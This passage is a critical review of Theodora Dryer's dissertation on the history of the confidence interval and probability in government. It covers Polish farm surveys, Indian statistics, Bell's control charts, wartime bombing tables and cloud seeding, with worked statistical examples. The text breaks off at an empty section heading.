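# Theodora Dryer's history of algorithmic computing and probability, 1920s to 1970s

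## The dissertation, its argument and the confidence interval

*Designing Certainty* (2019) is Theodora Dryer's doctoral dissertation at the University of California San Diego on the history of statistics and computing. It follows one statistical tool, the confidence interval, from Polish farm surveys of the 1920s through wartime bombing and weather control to the computer code of the 1970s. A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 95%. Dryer uses this history to argue that algorithmic decision-making took shape well before the digital computer, in attempts to manage war, farming, drought and money with the mathematics of probability.

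Dryer is a historian of science who later joined the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University. By September 2022, when she was a guest on Goldsmith and Dornan's podcast (*Water Justice & Technology Ep 2*, 2022), she led the institute's research on climate and water.

The dissertation draws on more than twenty archives and special collections, centred on the papers of Jerzy Neyman (1894-1981), the Polish statistician who designed the confidence interval and later created a statistics department of international stature at Berkeley (Lehmann 1994, *Jerzy Neyman*). Part of the record was lost in the war. The Gestapo murdered most of the Warsaw logicians and statisticians around Neyman and burned their libraries, and the London Blitz destroyed some of the material he had taken to University College London. Much of what survives about the interval's origins dates from the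 1970s and 1980s, when Neyman and his old collaborator Egon Pearson wrote to each other to settle their own history; one file holds 96 letters. Dryer admits that this made it hard to follow the story in the order it happened. Recollections from fifty years later, by the two people with the most at stake in who got the credit, are awkward evidence for what anyone intended in 1929.

Dryer set out to follow an object through its uses, not to write about Neyman. She considered several objects, including the simplex algorithm (a procedure for finding the best plan under constraints) and Monte Carlo methods (which estimate quantities by repeated random simulation), and chose the confidence interval because it kept turning up in her earlier research. During her 2017-18 fellowship at the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine, the project still had two main subjects. The Consortium's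 outline of *Designing Certainty* pairs a statistical model with an economic planning model and stops at 1961. Following a tool avoids a story of founding fathers, but a historian who goes only where the tool went learns little about planners who managed without it.

In the acknowledgements, Dryer writes that the dissertation will "soon" be a book. As of December 2026 no book appears to have come out, and the AI Now Institute's page for *Designing Certainty* still directs readers to the 2019 text. Parts of the dissertation have been published separately. The introduction reuses a short piece from 2018, "Algorithms under the Reign of Probability", and the chapter on American sugar beets became *Seeds of Control* (2023), in the collection *Algorithmic Modernity*. An article on the Polish and wartime material, "From Soil to Bombs", was in review at *Historical Studies in the Natural Sciences*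 in 2019 but seems never to have appeared. The journal published a different essay of hers in November 2019, *The New Critical History of Surveillance and Human Data*. The dissertation is still the text to consult for most of the argument.

### From crisis to technique

Dryer describes a cycle. Officials, economists or scientists declare a crisis and describe it as a lack of good information. In her example, a drought becomes a crisis of data about water scarcity. They put resources into a technique for producing or managing the data. If the drought continues or new trouble arrives, they put resources into another technique, and nobody deals with the drought in any other way. Dryer accepts that the droughts and wars were real, but she calls the official account of them a "design" of crisis because whoever gives the account decides what counts as a crisis and tends to profit from it.

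The cycle is hard to refute when stated this generally, because in any decade of the twentieth century some new statistical technique followed some crisis. A historical case is good evidence for it only if it shows officials choosing a technique when another remedy was available.

Several of Dryer's own terms recur in her cases. Algorithmic computing is the reordering of information by mathematical rules and computing technologies, whether people or machines do the calculating. A data architecture is a mathematical design, such as a confidence interval, that determines how people collect, test and use data. A computing landscape is land, with its people and politics, that someone measures and alters to produce data.

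In Dryer's account, the cycle begins with a crisis of confidence, in which officials and economists of the time blamed economic trouble on lost public trust in money, markets and statistics. She dates the crisis from 1900 to 1940, concedes that this is long for a single crisis, and prefers to speak of two waves. In the first, American economists explained the market depressions of 1890 and 1907 as failures of confidence, which set a precedent for increasingly technical accounts of confidence. After the First World War, this explanation spread to trade, the census and the new paper currencies. Germany's rentenmark had no liquid assets behind it, and in 1924 the economist Joseph Davis attributed its success mainly to a growing public belief that it would keep its value.

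S. N. D. North told the American Statistical Association in 1908 that the census office ought to point out the sources of error in its figures, so that nobody would misread them. In 1916 Harald Westergaard complained that statistical offices held more reports than anyone could digest. Every census and sample contained error, which damaged trust in the figures. This led to what Dryer calls confidence computing, the interwar practice of measuring error as probability to win trust in statistics.

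Her quotations show that the word was widely used, but they are less convincing as evidence of one crisis. North was warning of the harm that would follow if anything impaired trust in the census, not reporting that trust had gone. H. A. F. Lindsay, whose lament over India's trade Dryer also quotes, had in mind producers unsure of their markets and workers unsure of their wages. Better statistics could have solved only part of their problem, since they lacked buyers and steady jobs. Dryer herself connects bank panics, weak currencies and census error as a single crisis of information. The connection is plausible, but to support it she needs cases in which distrust of money or markets led someone to commission new statistics. Her main candidate is Poland, where Neyman's student Wacław Pytkowski made the first numerical calculations of a confidence interval.

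The "age of anxiety" in her title comes from a poem that W. H. Auden began in 1944. Historians have often applied the phrase to the Cold War, but Dryer starts the age after the First World War, when doctors were studying the worry that soldiers brought home. She defines anxiety as a fixation on the past, or captivity to it, that is expressed as "a conditioned worry about the future". The definition fits forecasting fairly well, since a forecaster also studies the past to predict what comes next. But this resemblance cannot show that anxious people built the models or that governments adopted them out of anxiety.

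Dryer distinguishes between uncertainty and certainty. She treats uncertainty as a technical quantity that is calculated, whereas certainty is "always a political project" because somebody has to accept the number as evidence and base a decision on it. For example, a survey may estimate that the average yield of a district's farms falls within some range, and a ministry that uses the survey to set a quota treats the matter as settled. Dryer calls the whole process of turning data into probabilities, and probabilities into claims on which decisions rest, (un)certainty work.

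### How the interval works

Dryer explains the confidence interval through a classroom exercise on telling the time, which Wayne Andrepont and Peter Dickenson published in 1978. "Three o'clock" is a point estimate and probably a little off, while "between three and four" is an interval estimate and more likely to be right. Only the full twenty-four hours is certain to be right, but that answer is useless, so the estimator accepts some risk of error in return for a narrower range.

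In the exercise itself, twelve students each draw nine values at random from a population whose mean, μ, they do not know. Each student works out the mean of the nine values, x̄, and their standard deviation, s, which measures how widely the values scatter. The interval is

x̄ ± t · s/√n

where n is the size of the sample, here nine. The quantity s/√n estimates how far a sample mean typically strays from μ. The multiplier t comes from a table and depends on the sample size and on the confidence level, the share of repeated samples in which the method is to succeed, which the students fix before they analyse the data. William Gosset, a brewer and statistician who wrote as "Student", devised the table for small samples, where s is itself only a rough guide to the scatter in the population.

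Suppose one student's nine values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6. Then s/√n is 6/3, or 2. At the 95% level, t is 2.306 and the interval runs from 45.4 to 54.6. At the 99% level, t rises to 3.355 and the interval widens, running from 43.3 to 56.7. More data would narrow the interval, so 36 values with the same mean and standard deviation would give a 95% interval of about 48 to 52.

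The recipe works because of a fact about repeated sampling. If the population follows the bell-shaped normal curve, the ratio (x̄ − μ)/(s/√n) varies from sample to sample in a way that statisticians can calculate exactly. For samples of nine it falls between −2.306 and 2.306 in 95% of cases. Rearranging the inequality leaves μ alone in the middle:

x̄ − 2.306 · s/√n ≤ μ ≤ x̄ + 2.306 · s/√n

μ is fixed, but the ends of the confidence interval change with each new sample. In 95% of samples, the interval contains μ.

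Dryer misstates the formula. She divides the whole of x̄ ± t·s by √9, when only t·s should be divided, and calls the limit with the minus sign the upper one. With the numbers above, her version would give an interval from 12.1 to 21.3, far from the sample mean of 50. She also calls the preselected 95% a p-value. A p-value is calculated from the data and is the probability, if a stated assumption were true, of a result at least as far from what that assumption predicts as the one observed. None of her historical claims depends on these mistakes.

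At the end of the exercise the class plots its intervals, and about 95% of them should cross the line that marks μ. With twelve students, 95% is 11.4 intervals, so the class cannot match the figure exactly. If the samples are independent, the chance that all twelve intervals contain μ is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%, and the chance of exactly one miss is 34%. Dryer observes that students may either put their values back before the next student draws or keep them, and that the choice changes the mathematics. The change is limited, because each student's own interval is equally reliable either way, but if the students keep their values the twelve results are no longer independent.

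### What the 95% describes

The philosopher Ian Hacking, whose 2001 textbook Dryer quotes, distinguishes two statements that people often confuse. The first is that the unknown quantity has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. The second is that we estimate the quantity to lie in this interval, using a method that is right with probability at least 95%. Only the second follows from the calculation.

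Suppose μ is really 56. The student's interval, 45.4 to 54.6, does not contain it, so it would be absurd to say the interval has a 95% chance of containing 56. If μ were 51, the same interval would certainly contain it. The student cannot tell which is the case, but not knowing does not make the probability 95%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the error to confusing what is known before anyone sees the data, that the procedure has a fixed chance of success, with what is known afterwards. Greenland and colleagues add, in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, that even the procedure has its stated chance of success only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. A biased sample, for example, can produce a 95% interval around the wrong number.

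A statistician can meaningfully make Hacking's statement about the particular interval by computing a Bayesian credible interval, but this requires a prior distribution, which is an explicit assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in. The 95% in a confidence interval also does not predict what a repeat of the study will find. According to *On variation and uncertainty*, the mean of a second sample lands inside the first sample's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because the second mean has sampling error of its own.

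Dryer reproduces Hacking's pair of statements but then blurs the distinction between them. In her paraphrase, the statistician is "95% confident" both that the interval contains the value and that the estimate produced by the method is correct. But the estimate produced by the method is the particular interval, so her paraphrase gives the reading Hacking warned against. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports the same mistake among people with long experience and substantial education.

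The name "confidence interval" adds to the confusion, and *On variation and uncertainty* proposes "estimation interval" as a less misleading one. All this gives Dryer some support, because users easily mistake a figure that describes a procedure for assurance about a single result, which is close to the shift from uncertainty to certainty that she wants to trace. But present-day studies of misreading cannot show whether anyone in the 1920s chose the word "confidence" to reassure the public.

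### Intervals, tests and curves

In the abstract, Dryer calls confidence intervals "statistical hypothesis tests". A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding whether data count against a stated assumption, with a fixed rate of false alarms. Neyman worked on both hypothesis testing and estimation by confidence intervals, which Lehmann lists as separate theories. Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) presents the interval as a way of estimating.

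The two are closely related, though. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* explains that if a 95% interval leaves out the value that a test assumes, the p-value is below 0.05. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects that value. In the student's sample, the mean is 5 units away from an assumed μ of 45, which is 2.5 times s/√n and so beyond the cut-off of 2.306. The test rejects 45, which lies just outside the interval of 45.4 to 54.6. An assumed mean of 46 gives a ratio of 2.0, so the test does not reject it. The 95% interval consists of all the values that the test does not reject.

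At the 99% level the cut-off rises to 3.355, and the interval now includes 45 too, although the nine values have not changed. Whether 45 is a believable mean therefore depends on a level that somebody chose in advance, and no theorem determines which level to choose. The mathematics supports Dryer's view of certainty better than her own exposition does.

Dryer also says, loosely, that a 95% interval covers 95% of the area under a normal curve. Whether this is true depends on the curve. In a normal population with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6, 95% of the individual values lie between about 38 and 62, however many one collects. An interval for the mean is narrower and shrinks as the sample grows. The relevant 95% of area is under the curve that shows how the ratio (x̄ − μ)/(s/√n) varies across repeated samples. Dryer partly concedes this when she remarks that the bell curve leaves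 out the many layers of calculation.

Little of her history depends on any of this. If a ministry trusted a figure because a probability calculation supported it, it hardly matters whether the calculation was an interval or a test. Her loose use of the term does more to weaken the claim that she is following one tool. Dryer places intervals in a "larger family" with p-values, statistical significance and correlation, and "confidence interval logics" can cover much of that family. A table giving the chance that a bomb hits its target, or a test of whether seeded clouds yielded more rain, belongs to the history of probability in government without being a confidence interval. Showing that the interval itself travelled from Polish farms to computer code requires checking which calculation people made in each place.

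## Farm statistics in Poland, India and the United States, 1920s and 1930s

Poland regained its independence in 1918, after more than a century of Russian, Prussian and Austrian rule, and inherited its farm records from all three. Officials knew least about farms under 20 hectares. Together these produced most of the country's crops, but each was so small that its profits were hard to judge. In 1927, according to Dryer, agriculture made up 62% of the national product and peasants owned 68% of the arable land. Investment was arriving from France and the United States, and the state's new Department of Agricultural Economics wanted a way to assess what the small farms earned.

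This only partly fits the crisis of confidence. In 1923 the American economist E. Dana Durand wrote that it would take years to restore the peasant's confidence in the advantage of growing more than he needed, and a survey of farm profits is relevant to that doubt. But Dryer attributes to the złoty a hyperinflation that had destroyed the Polish mark, the currency the złoty replaced in 1924. The department collected its data in 1927 and 1928, and 1927 was a profitable year. A wish to attract and place capital explains the survey at least as well as public distrust does.

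Other remedies were also under discussion. In 1921 Henryk Arctowski, an analyst from Lwów, wrote that peasants could not settle the devastated eastern provinces without housing, farm stock and implements. Poland would be a strong case of the cycle from crisis to technique if officials had paid for statistics instead of such aid. Dryer shows that they paid for statistics, but not that this spending replaced the aid.

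### What Pytkowski calculated

In 1928 Jerzy Neyman secured space for a statistics laboratory at the Nencki Institute for Experimental Biology in Warsaw. It had two rooms, two electric adding machines and two Odhner arithmometers (hand-cranked calculators). One of his three student workers, Wacław Pytkowski, was training as an agricultural engineer. Witold Staniewicz, the department's director, gave Pytkowski the data on small farms. One question was how spending another 100 złoty would change the income of a farm of a given type if nothing else about the farm changed.

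The usual tool for such a question was regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while other quantities stay fixed. Pytkowski thought that a single regression for all the farms would be inaccurate and require too much arithmetic, so he grouped the farms by size, by outlay (in intervals of 300 złoty) and by the capital they had in cows, and calculated a separate regression for each group. Dryer says the grouping took account of the "provincial idiosyncrasies" of Polish farming, but none of these groupings was by province, and the reasons she quotes from Pytkowski are about accuracy and labour.

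Chance has more influence on the results from small groups. Pytkowski allowed for this by using Student's t, the multiplier for small samples, to set limits on either side of his estimate. He also chose the risk of error in advance, for example 0.05.

Suppose an extra 100 złoty of outlay goes with an extra 60 złoty of gross income in one group of 30 farms, and chance typically shifts this estimate by 15 złoty. With three factors in the regression and a 0.05 risk of error, t is about 2.06, so the limits are 60 ± 31, or 29 and 91 złoty. Because the whole range is above 0 and below 100, an adviser could conclude, at that risk of error, that more spending raises income on these farms but does not pay for itself.

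Dryer presents Pytkowski's calculation as dissent from English statistics, which in her account measured error only after the analysis was over. Her example of English practice is a formula she calls R. A. Fisher's coefficient of determination. It appears to be (1 − r²)/√n, the standard error of a correlation coefficient in large samples, so the English were already measuring sampling error. Pytkowski's t also came from an English brewer. His procedure differs from her English example in using a pair of limits with a risk chosen beforehand.

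The state commissioned this work, but Dryer does not indicate that any ministry changed a loan, a price or a quota because of it. In the preface to Pytkowski's 1932 study, Neyman warned that one publication could not solve the small-farm problem, because crop and soil prices in 1927 and 1928 were radically different from those of the economic crisis that began in 1929. The limits allowed for chance in the choice of farms but not for a collapse in prices.

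### Dodder in the clover

Józef Przyborowski and Henryk Wileński did some of the most practical work in Neyman's circle, without using confidence intervals. At a seed station in Cracow, they tested sacks of red clover for dodder, a parasitic plant that invades crops. They asked whether the number of dodder seeds in a random sample followed Poisson's law, which gives the probability of each possible count when the seeds are scattered evenly through the sack. If samples contain m dodder seeds on average, the chance of finding none is e^(−m).

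Przyborowski and Wileński argued that dodder seed was unevenly spread through sacks of clover seed because it was heavier and sank as the sacks travelled over broken roads. If a whole sack averaged three dodder seeds per sample but the top averaged only one, a properly random sample would contain no dodder 5% of the time, while a sample from the top would contain none 37% of the time. They drew up new tables that compared the top of the sack with the bottom.

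Dryer reads this as (un)certainty work. It is among her best examples, because the two men questioned whether the seed sorter had sampled at random before they trusted the formula. It also shows that her subject extends well beyond the confidence interval. The same circle produced a true confidence interval in 1935, when Neyman and two bacteriologists, T. Matuszewski and J. Supińska, put 95% limits on the concentration of bacteria in a liquid.

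### Was it the first confidence interval?

Dryer places the first numerical calculations of the confidence interval in Warsaw in 1929. In her account, Neyman proposed the idea that year in a lecture at the University of Warsaw, and Pytkowski took it up. She has no transcript of the lecture and relies on a reference to it in Pytkowski's study, which came out in 1932. Pytkowski could therefore have done the calculations at any time between 1929 and 1932.

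It is also unclear who influenced whom. Krzyśko (2024), in *Topicality of the scientific achievements of Jerzy Spława-Neyman (1894–1981)*, writes that Pytkowski's 1932 paper inspired Neyman to define confidence intervals. Both accounts may be partly right, if Neyman sketched the idea in a lecture and a student's farm problem later led him to state it properly. Krzyśko adds that Neyman was not the method's only creator.

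Two other candidates are close in date. In 1927, two years before the Warsaw lecture, the Harvard statistician Edwin B. Wilson published an interval for a proportion, such as a death rate, that followed the logic of the confidence interval. For any true rate p, the rate in a sample of n typically differs from p by √(p(1−p)/n). Wilson's interval contained every value of p that was not too far from the observed rate by this measure. He also pointed out that the true rate either lies in a given range or does not, so the probability that it does is 1 or 0.

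Fisher's fiducial argument followed in 1930. He saw that some quantities, such as the ratio (x̄ − μ)/(s/√n), vary from sample to sample in a known way whatever the value of the unknown μ. A statistician can therefore make a probability statement about μ without first assuming which values are plausible. Zabell (1992) writes in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument* that the original argument was "virtually indistinguishable" from Neyman's approach, although Fisher wanted to restrict its use to suit his view of inductive reasoning. The conflict became apparent later, when Fisher tried to extend the argument to several unknowns.

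Neyman claimed less for himself than Dryer does for him. The English term "confidence interval" comes from *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934), a paper on sampling that he read to the Royal Statistical Society in London. In it he credited Fisher with removing the need for prior probabilities, and remarked that the solution was "already contained" in Fisher's table of t, published long before anyone wrote about the problem in these terms. He wrote that the new methods were often exactly the ones already in use, especially for large samples, and that the theory mainly gave a rigorous justification for what people had believed on intuition. Some of this may be courtesy to his hosts. But if he was right, other people had worked out the same numbers before Pytkowski without calling them a confidence interval.

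Neyman still considered the justification a revolution in statistics, and he developed it in full in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). His example there of a fixed but unknown value is the average income of London's permanent residents in 1935. He saw no practical meaning in asking for the probability that this average lay between £100 and £300.

Pytkowski's calculation may well be the earliest made under the name of confidence and within Neyman's way of thinking, but Wilson's interval of the same kind came before it. This matters for Dryer's argument that the method grew out of Polish farm reform. Wilson in Massachusetts and Fisher in England arrived at nearly the same idea within three years, so the mathematics does not seem to have depended on conditions in Poland, although Polish farms gave Neyman's group a use for it.

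The 1934 paper does support Dryer on another point, the link between crisis and technique. Neyman attributed the popularity of sampling partly to "the general crisis" and the scarcity of money, since the people who commissioned surveys wanted results within months or weeks. He cited a lack of time and money for a full count but did not mention any loss of public trust.

### Rice and body measurement in India

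Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, a Cambridge-trained admirer of English statistics, built a laboratory in Calcutta (now Kolkata) that became the Indian Statistical Institute in 1931. The colonial government's agricultural council funded its farm research. Its staff surveyed crops, pests, soil and milk yields, and also measured people's bodies, a practice with a long colonial history in India. In a Bengal survey of 1945, Mahalanobis and his colleagues sorted 3,250 people by caste, religion and ethnic group and compared the groups' average measurements. Dryer argues that such work gave caste a scientific backing, and the survey's design supports her in so far as it took the categories as given. Her farm example is less clear. In 1936 Santipriya Bose studied the rice trade at Bolpur and counted hired labour in man-days, but could not put a reliable figure on the labour of the cultivator, who also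 supplied the capital and bore most of the risk. Dryer concludes that the calculations reaffirmed the existing order of labour. Yet in a footnote she quotes a summary of the study from the institute's journal, which includes a complaint that most of the profit went to middlemen and a suggestion for a rice pool with a working capital of a million rupees. Dryer does not say whether anyone set one up.

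### The control chart

For the United States, Dryer turns to a chart for judging the quality of manufactured parts. Walter Shewhart, an inspector turned researcher in the Bell telephone companies, designed it in 1924. Victoria Mial and Marion Carter, who worked as computers (people who did calculations), carried out the large data analysis behind it. The companies made 150,000 telephone transmitters a year. Testing every one would have cost too much, and some tests destroyed the part. The carbon inside a transmitter also varied with temperature, gas and vibration during manufacture, so no two batches were quite alike.

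The inspector had to tell ordinary variation from a fault in the process. Shewhart used past data to calculate limits on how much samples should vary by chance. A process whose samples stay within those limits is in statistical control, and the inspector leaves it alone. A sample outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause. Shewhart's sheet tracked four figures for each set of measurements, including the average and the standard deviation, but the same reasoning works for the share of defective parts.

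Suppose 2% of transmitters have been defective in the past and an inspector tests samples of 400. The share of defective parts in a sample will typically stray from 2% by

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.007, or 0.7%.

Three times this, the "three-sigma" distance, is 2.1%. The limits are 2% ± 2.1%, or 0 to 4.1%, since a share cannot be negative. A sample with 16 defective transmitters (4%) passes, while one with 17 (4.25%) triggers a search. If nothing has changed, only three or four samples in a thousand will contain 17 or more. If bad carbon pushes the true rate up to 5%, about four samples in five will trigger a search. If the rate rises only to 3%, about nine samples in ten will still pass.

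Narrower limits would catch the smaller fault sooner, but inspectors would also end up looking for faults that do not exist. The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Dryer is right that the chart replaced part of the inspector's judgment with a rule, although somebody still had to set the rule and find the broken machine. She also notes that Shewhart advertised how little labour the chart required of a computer, without counting the thousands of observations that Mial and Carter had already worked through.

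A control chart and a confidence interval have different uses. For the chart, the inspector assumes a defect rate of 2% and calculates where the next sample should fall. Someone who found 8 defective transmitters in 400 and did not know the true rate would instead estimate it with an interval, which Wilson's method puts at 1.0% to 3.9% at the 95% level. Both calculations start from the variation between samples, but Shewhart did not need Neyman's theory. He designed his chart five years before the Warsaw lecture.

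### From transmitters to sugar beets

W. Edwards Deming, a mathematician at the Department of Agriculture, became interested in Shewhart's work in the late 1920s. In 1933 he arranged for Shewhart to lecture at the department's Graduate School, which taught government employees in the early mornings and evenings. The first lecture coincided with Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration. Shewhart returned in 1938, and Deming edited his lectures into a book the following year. By Dryer's count, about half of the eleven books that the school published promoted quality control, which is good evidence of an effect on training but weaker evidence of an effect on farming.

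Deming told agricultural researchers that they had the same problems as manufacturers and that statistical control was the goal of all experimentation. He also recognized that predictions can be tested quickly in a factory, which makes parts by the thousand, but that testing them on a crop may take years of sowing and harvesting. In 1934 he wrote that the ideal state of control was attainable in industry but hardly ever in the laboratory. It is even harder to attain in a beet field, which has one harvest a year and different weather each time.

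Neyman came from London in the spring of 1937 to lecture at the school, and 221 people attended. He used the clover and bacteria studies as examples, and on 7 April he lectured on Polish trials of sugar beets. A committee bought seed from competing firms on the open market and sent it to experimental stations under code numbers instead of the producers' names. Dryer takes the statistical problem to be estimating where the seed came from, but the code numbers make more sense as a precaution against favouritism, since the aim was to find the sweetest variety. In four of the thirteen trials, the experimenters also entered seed from a single bag as if it were several varieties. Any difference in sweetness between identical seeds had to be experimental error, so these entries showed how far to trust the other results.

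Neyman called the identical seed a "control". Fisher, who had lectured at the school in 1936, used the word for the animals in an experiment that did not receive the treatment. Shewhart meant a stable process, and New Deal officials meant government power over production and prices. Dryer concedes that the word's meaning shifted, but she argues that these people were building one "control state". Her chapter has no example of anyone drawing a control chart for a beet field, and the lectures show only that the ideas reached the same audience, not that one kind of control led to another.

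Her liveliest example of control in farm research is a simple significance test, and it does not use the chart either. In 1936 John Mohler, an official at the department, told the school about a Dr Dorset, who wanted to know how often to repeat an experiment, which Dryer describes as a field trial of sugar beets. A statistician told him that seven positive results in a row left a 1 in 128 chance of error, and ten in a row 1 in 1,024. These figures are the chances of getting that many positive results in a row if positive and negative were equally likely, like heads and tails on a fair coin. They are not the probability that Dorset's conclusion was wrong. The advice probably did still affect how many trials he ran.

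Dryer published the chapter in 2023 as *Seeds of Control*, and the "control logics" of its original subtitle became "control algorithms". The new word suits Shewhart's chart, a procedure of calculating, comparing and acting, better than it suits sugar policy. Congress passed the Sugar Act in 1937, the year of Neyman's lectures, to rescue the industry and to deal with child labour. Dryer connects the act to the lectures by their date and subject, but she does not show a legislator or administrator using an interval or a chart to write or apply the act.

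The chapter's clearest link between policy and statistics comes from Charles Sarle of the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, who said in 1947 that when governments adopt production controls and price supports in a depression, demand for farm statistics rises "almost overnight". An official who must set a quota needs to know what farmers are growing. This fits Dryer's cycle, except that the policy came first and the technique served it.

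Dryer describes how sugar companies calculated how many workers they needed and how long the picking would take. In Michigan they hired Mexican migrants on seasonal contracts, advanced them cash, and deducted it from what the companies owed the farmers for their beets. In Minnesota in 1933, 80% of the field workers were white. By 1937 almost three-quarters of the beet labourers in the Red River Valley were Mexican American. This is the clearest effect of policy on people in the chapter. Dryer attributes it to New Deal legislation, which encouraged white farm owners to turn again to migrant labour, and not to anything that Shewhart, Deming or Neyman taught.

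## Bombing analysis and cloud seeding, 1940s to 1970s

The effect of statistics on government decisions is easier to show in the Second World War than in the beet fields, because the armed forces asked for specific numbers. In November 1942 Allied troops landed in North Africa, and American planners wanted to know how much bombing was needed to clear a path through the land mines on an invasion beach. Warren Weaver, director of the government's Applied Mathematics Panel, restated this as a problem in probability, and Neyman's Statistical Laboratory at Berkeley took it on.

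Dryer reconstructs the bombing analysis from Neyman's papers. Neyman worked on it with Elizabeth Scott, Evelyn Fix and the human computer Emma Lehmer, and George Pólya at Stanford helped with the theory. Their main records were bombardiers' charts, which showed when each bomb left the plane and when it should have left, and aerial photographs, which showed where the bombs fell. The group used these to estimate the aiming error, which is how far the centre of a bomb pattern typically lands from the target, and the dispersion, which is how widely the bombs scatter.

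Combat records were patchy, so in December 1942 Neyman went to Eglin Field, a proving ground in Florida, to arrange trials that would check the group's probability tables. The commanding general was sceptical at first but ordered the test. The site was 400,000 acres of national forest that Franklin Roosevelt had transferred to the War Department two years earlier. The Muscogee and Choctaw had lived there until their forced removal in the 1830s. After the trials the group promoted 400 feet as the standard error, though other mathematicians and people in the military disputed the figure.

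### From an error to an order

In Dryer's example from the group's 1944 report, one formation of planes clears a strip 500 feet long and the beach is 400 feet across. The aim can therefore be off by only 50 feet either way. If aiming errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 400 feet, a formation has about a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of F formations succeeds is

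1 − 0.9^F

which passes 90% at 22 formations and 95% at 29. Dryer quotes the same two numbers from the group's table.

The table does not estimate anything, although she calls it a set of confidence intervals. It gives chances of success calculated from an aiming error taken as known, and its "intervals" are the ranges of beach and strip sizes that require the same number of formations. A confidence interval for the 400-foot aiming error would have been more useful. The Eglin crews flew in clear weather without being shot at. If the error in combat were 600 feet, 22 formations would succeed about 78% of the time, not 90%.

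Dryer's wider argument is about how such a calculation becomes a yes-or-no decision. Somebody picks a probability of success, say 90%, and reads from the table the number of formations that is "just sufficient". An officer who receives the number 22 no longer sees the one-in-ten chance of failure, or the doubts about the 400 feet. Dryer connects this to a 1945 article by Herbert Simon, later a founder of decision theory, who wrote that statistical tests must give yes-or-no answers. She contrasts him with Mahalanobis, who insisted in 1950 that prediction is "never absolutely certain". The two positions are compatible, since Simon was writing about decisions and Mahalanobis about estimates. Statistics also had yes-or-no rules before the war, such as Shewhart's control chart.

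### Destruction data and bombsight optics

Dryer uses the term "destruction data" for information that comes from mass destruction, that analysts value more for its quantity than its accuracy, and that they use only to plan more bombing. She has good evidence for the last point, since the mathematician Jacob Bronowski wrote that the purpose of analysing past raids was to help plan future ones. Her evidence that analysts valued quantity over accuracy is weaker. Neyman's 1943 statement that further trials "prove nothing unless they are made in very large numbers" is ordinary advice about small samples and does not suggest that he was indifferent to accuracy. Dryer also argues that judging raids by whether predictions came true drew attention away from the people the raids killed, who numbered in the tens of thousands in Dresden, Hamburg and Tokyo alone.

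Dryer uses "bombsight optics" to mean the pictures and instruments that made a bombed place calculable. The analysts drew a beach as a rectangle and the effect of each bomb as a circle. Officers and mathematicians discussed tactics using nomograms, charts that give an answer when the user lines up known values. In the plane, an intervalometer spaced the bombs, and the Norden and Sperry bombsights corrected for gravity, air drag and wind. In early 1943 Neyman proposed an instrument that would give the probability of several hits at once, but he warned Weaver that it could not replace the computations.

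Derrick Lehmer, Emma's husband, went further with his "Optical Method", which he circulated in August 1944 and revised in May 1945. An endless loop of film would project several hundred bomb patterns onto a picture of the target, each shifted by an amount that Lehmer took from Mahalanobis's table of random draws from a normal distribution. An operator could then count the hits instead of using formulas. The method was a form of Monte Carlo calculation. With 400 frames, an estimated hit rate of 50% would typically be off by 2.5 percentage points.

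That margin accounts for the number of frames but not for how realistic the patterns were. One critic objected that a real bomb fall is "termed a pattern by courtesy only", and Lehmer conceded that his device probably would not predict actual results accurately.

Dryer presents the machine as a precursor of drone technology, but she offers little evidence beyond the fact that both combine an aerial image of a target with a calculation. She mentions later patents on "target seeking missiles" but doesn't trace any of them to Lehmer. His projector was for planning raids and could not steer anything.

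### Rain for sale

Water droplets in a cloud can stay liquid well below freezing. If ice crystals form among them, the crystals grow and may fall as snow or rain. *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth* (2024) explains that a shortage of particles on which ice can form limits natural precipitation, so seeding a cloud with such particles may produce more. The Special Commission on Weather Modification's *Weather and Climate Modification* credits Irving Langmuir and Vincent Schaefer of General Electric with the first seeding, using dry ice, and their colleague Bernard Vonnegut with showing soon afterwards that silver iodide smoke also worked.

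That was in 1946, which conflicts with Dryer's chronology. She cites a newspaper article dated October 1945 about Michigan farmers who had used silver iodide generators since 1941. Either the date or the description of the method must be wrong. She also writes that the Precipitation Control Company of Phoenix asked the Navajo for money in 1945, a year before it was founded.

The Salt River Valley Water Users, who supplied the Phoenix area, had spent more than $120,000 on cloud seeding by July 1950. Ranchers in New Mexico and counties in Wyoming and Montana paid Irving Krick's company in Denver for seeding. The Army Signal Corps had a contract with General Electric for experiments in New Mexico. In 1952 California's water board hired Neyman's laboratory to find out whether seeding produced rain.

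In 1949 Howard Gorman, a Navajo councilman, persuaded the Navajo council to hire the Phoenix company for $2,500, though almost half the members opposed him. The council set aside another $5,000 to carry water to the sheep if the seeding failed, and told the company to avoid Hopi land. Hopi people had already complained about seeding over the Roosevelt Dam in 1947. By 1950 councilman Billy Becenti was saying that artificial rain, if it was possible at all, would benefit only white people. Another member suggested that the rainmakers drop receipts from their planes whenever they thought they had made rain, because nobody else could tell. The council refused to pay for a second round. According to Dryer, the company then obtained money from federal funds intended for the rehabilitation of the Navajo and Hopi.

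Dryer places this contract in a longer history of counts made on Native land. In the 1930s the Bureau of Indian Affairs and the Soil Conservation Service responded to drought and overgrazing by counting Navajo herds in standard "sheep units" and slaughtering the excess. The historian Marsha Weisiger, on whom Dryer relies, describes how Navajo women, whose households depended on the sheep and goats, led the resistance. The herders disputed the official figures, but the agencies acted on them anyway. The stock reduction is one of the better examples of the cycle from crisis to technique.

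The seeding is a weaker case of Indigenous land as a computing landscape. The Navajo paid the company to seed clouds over their land, but Dryer does not trace any rainfall reading from there into the Berkeley analyses. The Arizona experiments that Neyman's group analysed were over the Santa Catalina Mountains near Tucson, at the other end of the state.

### Would it have rained anyway?

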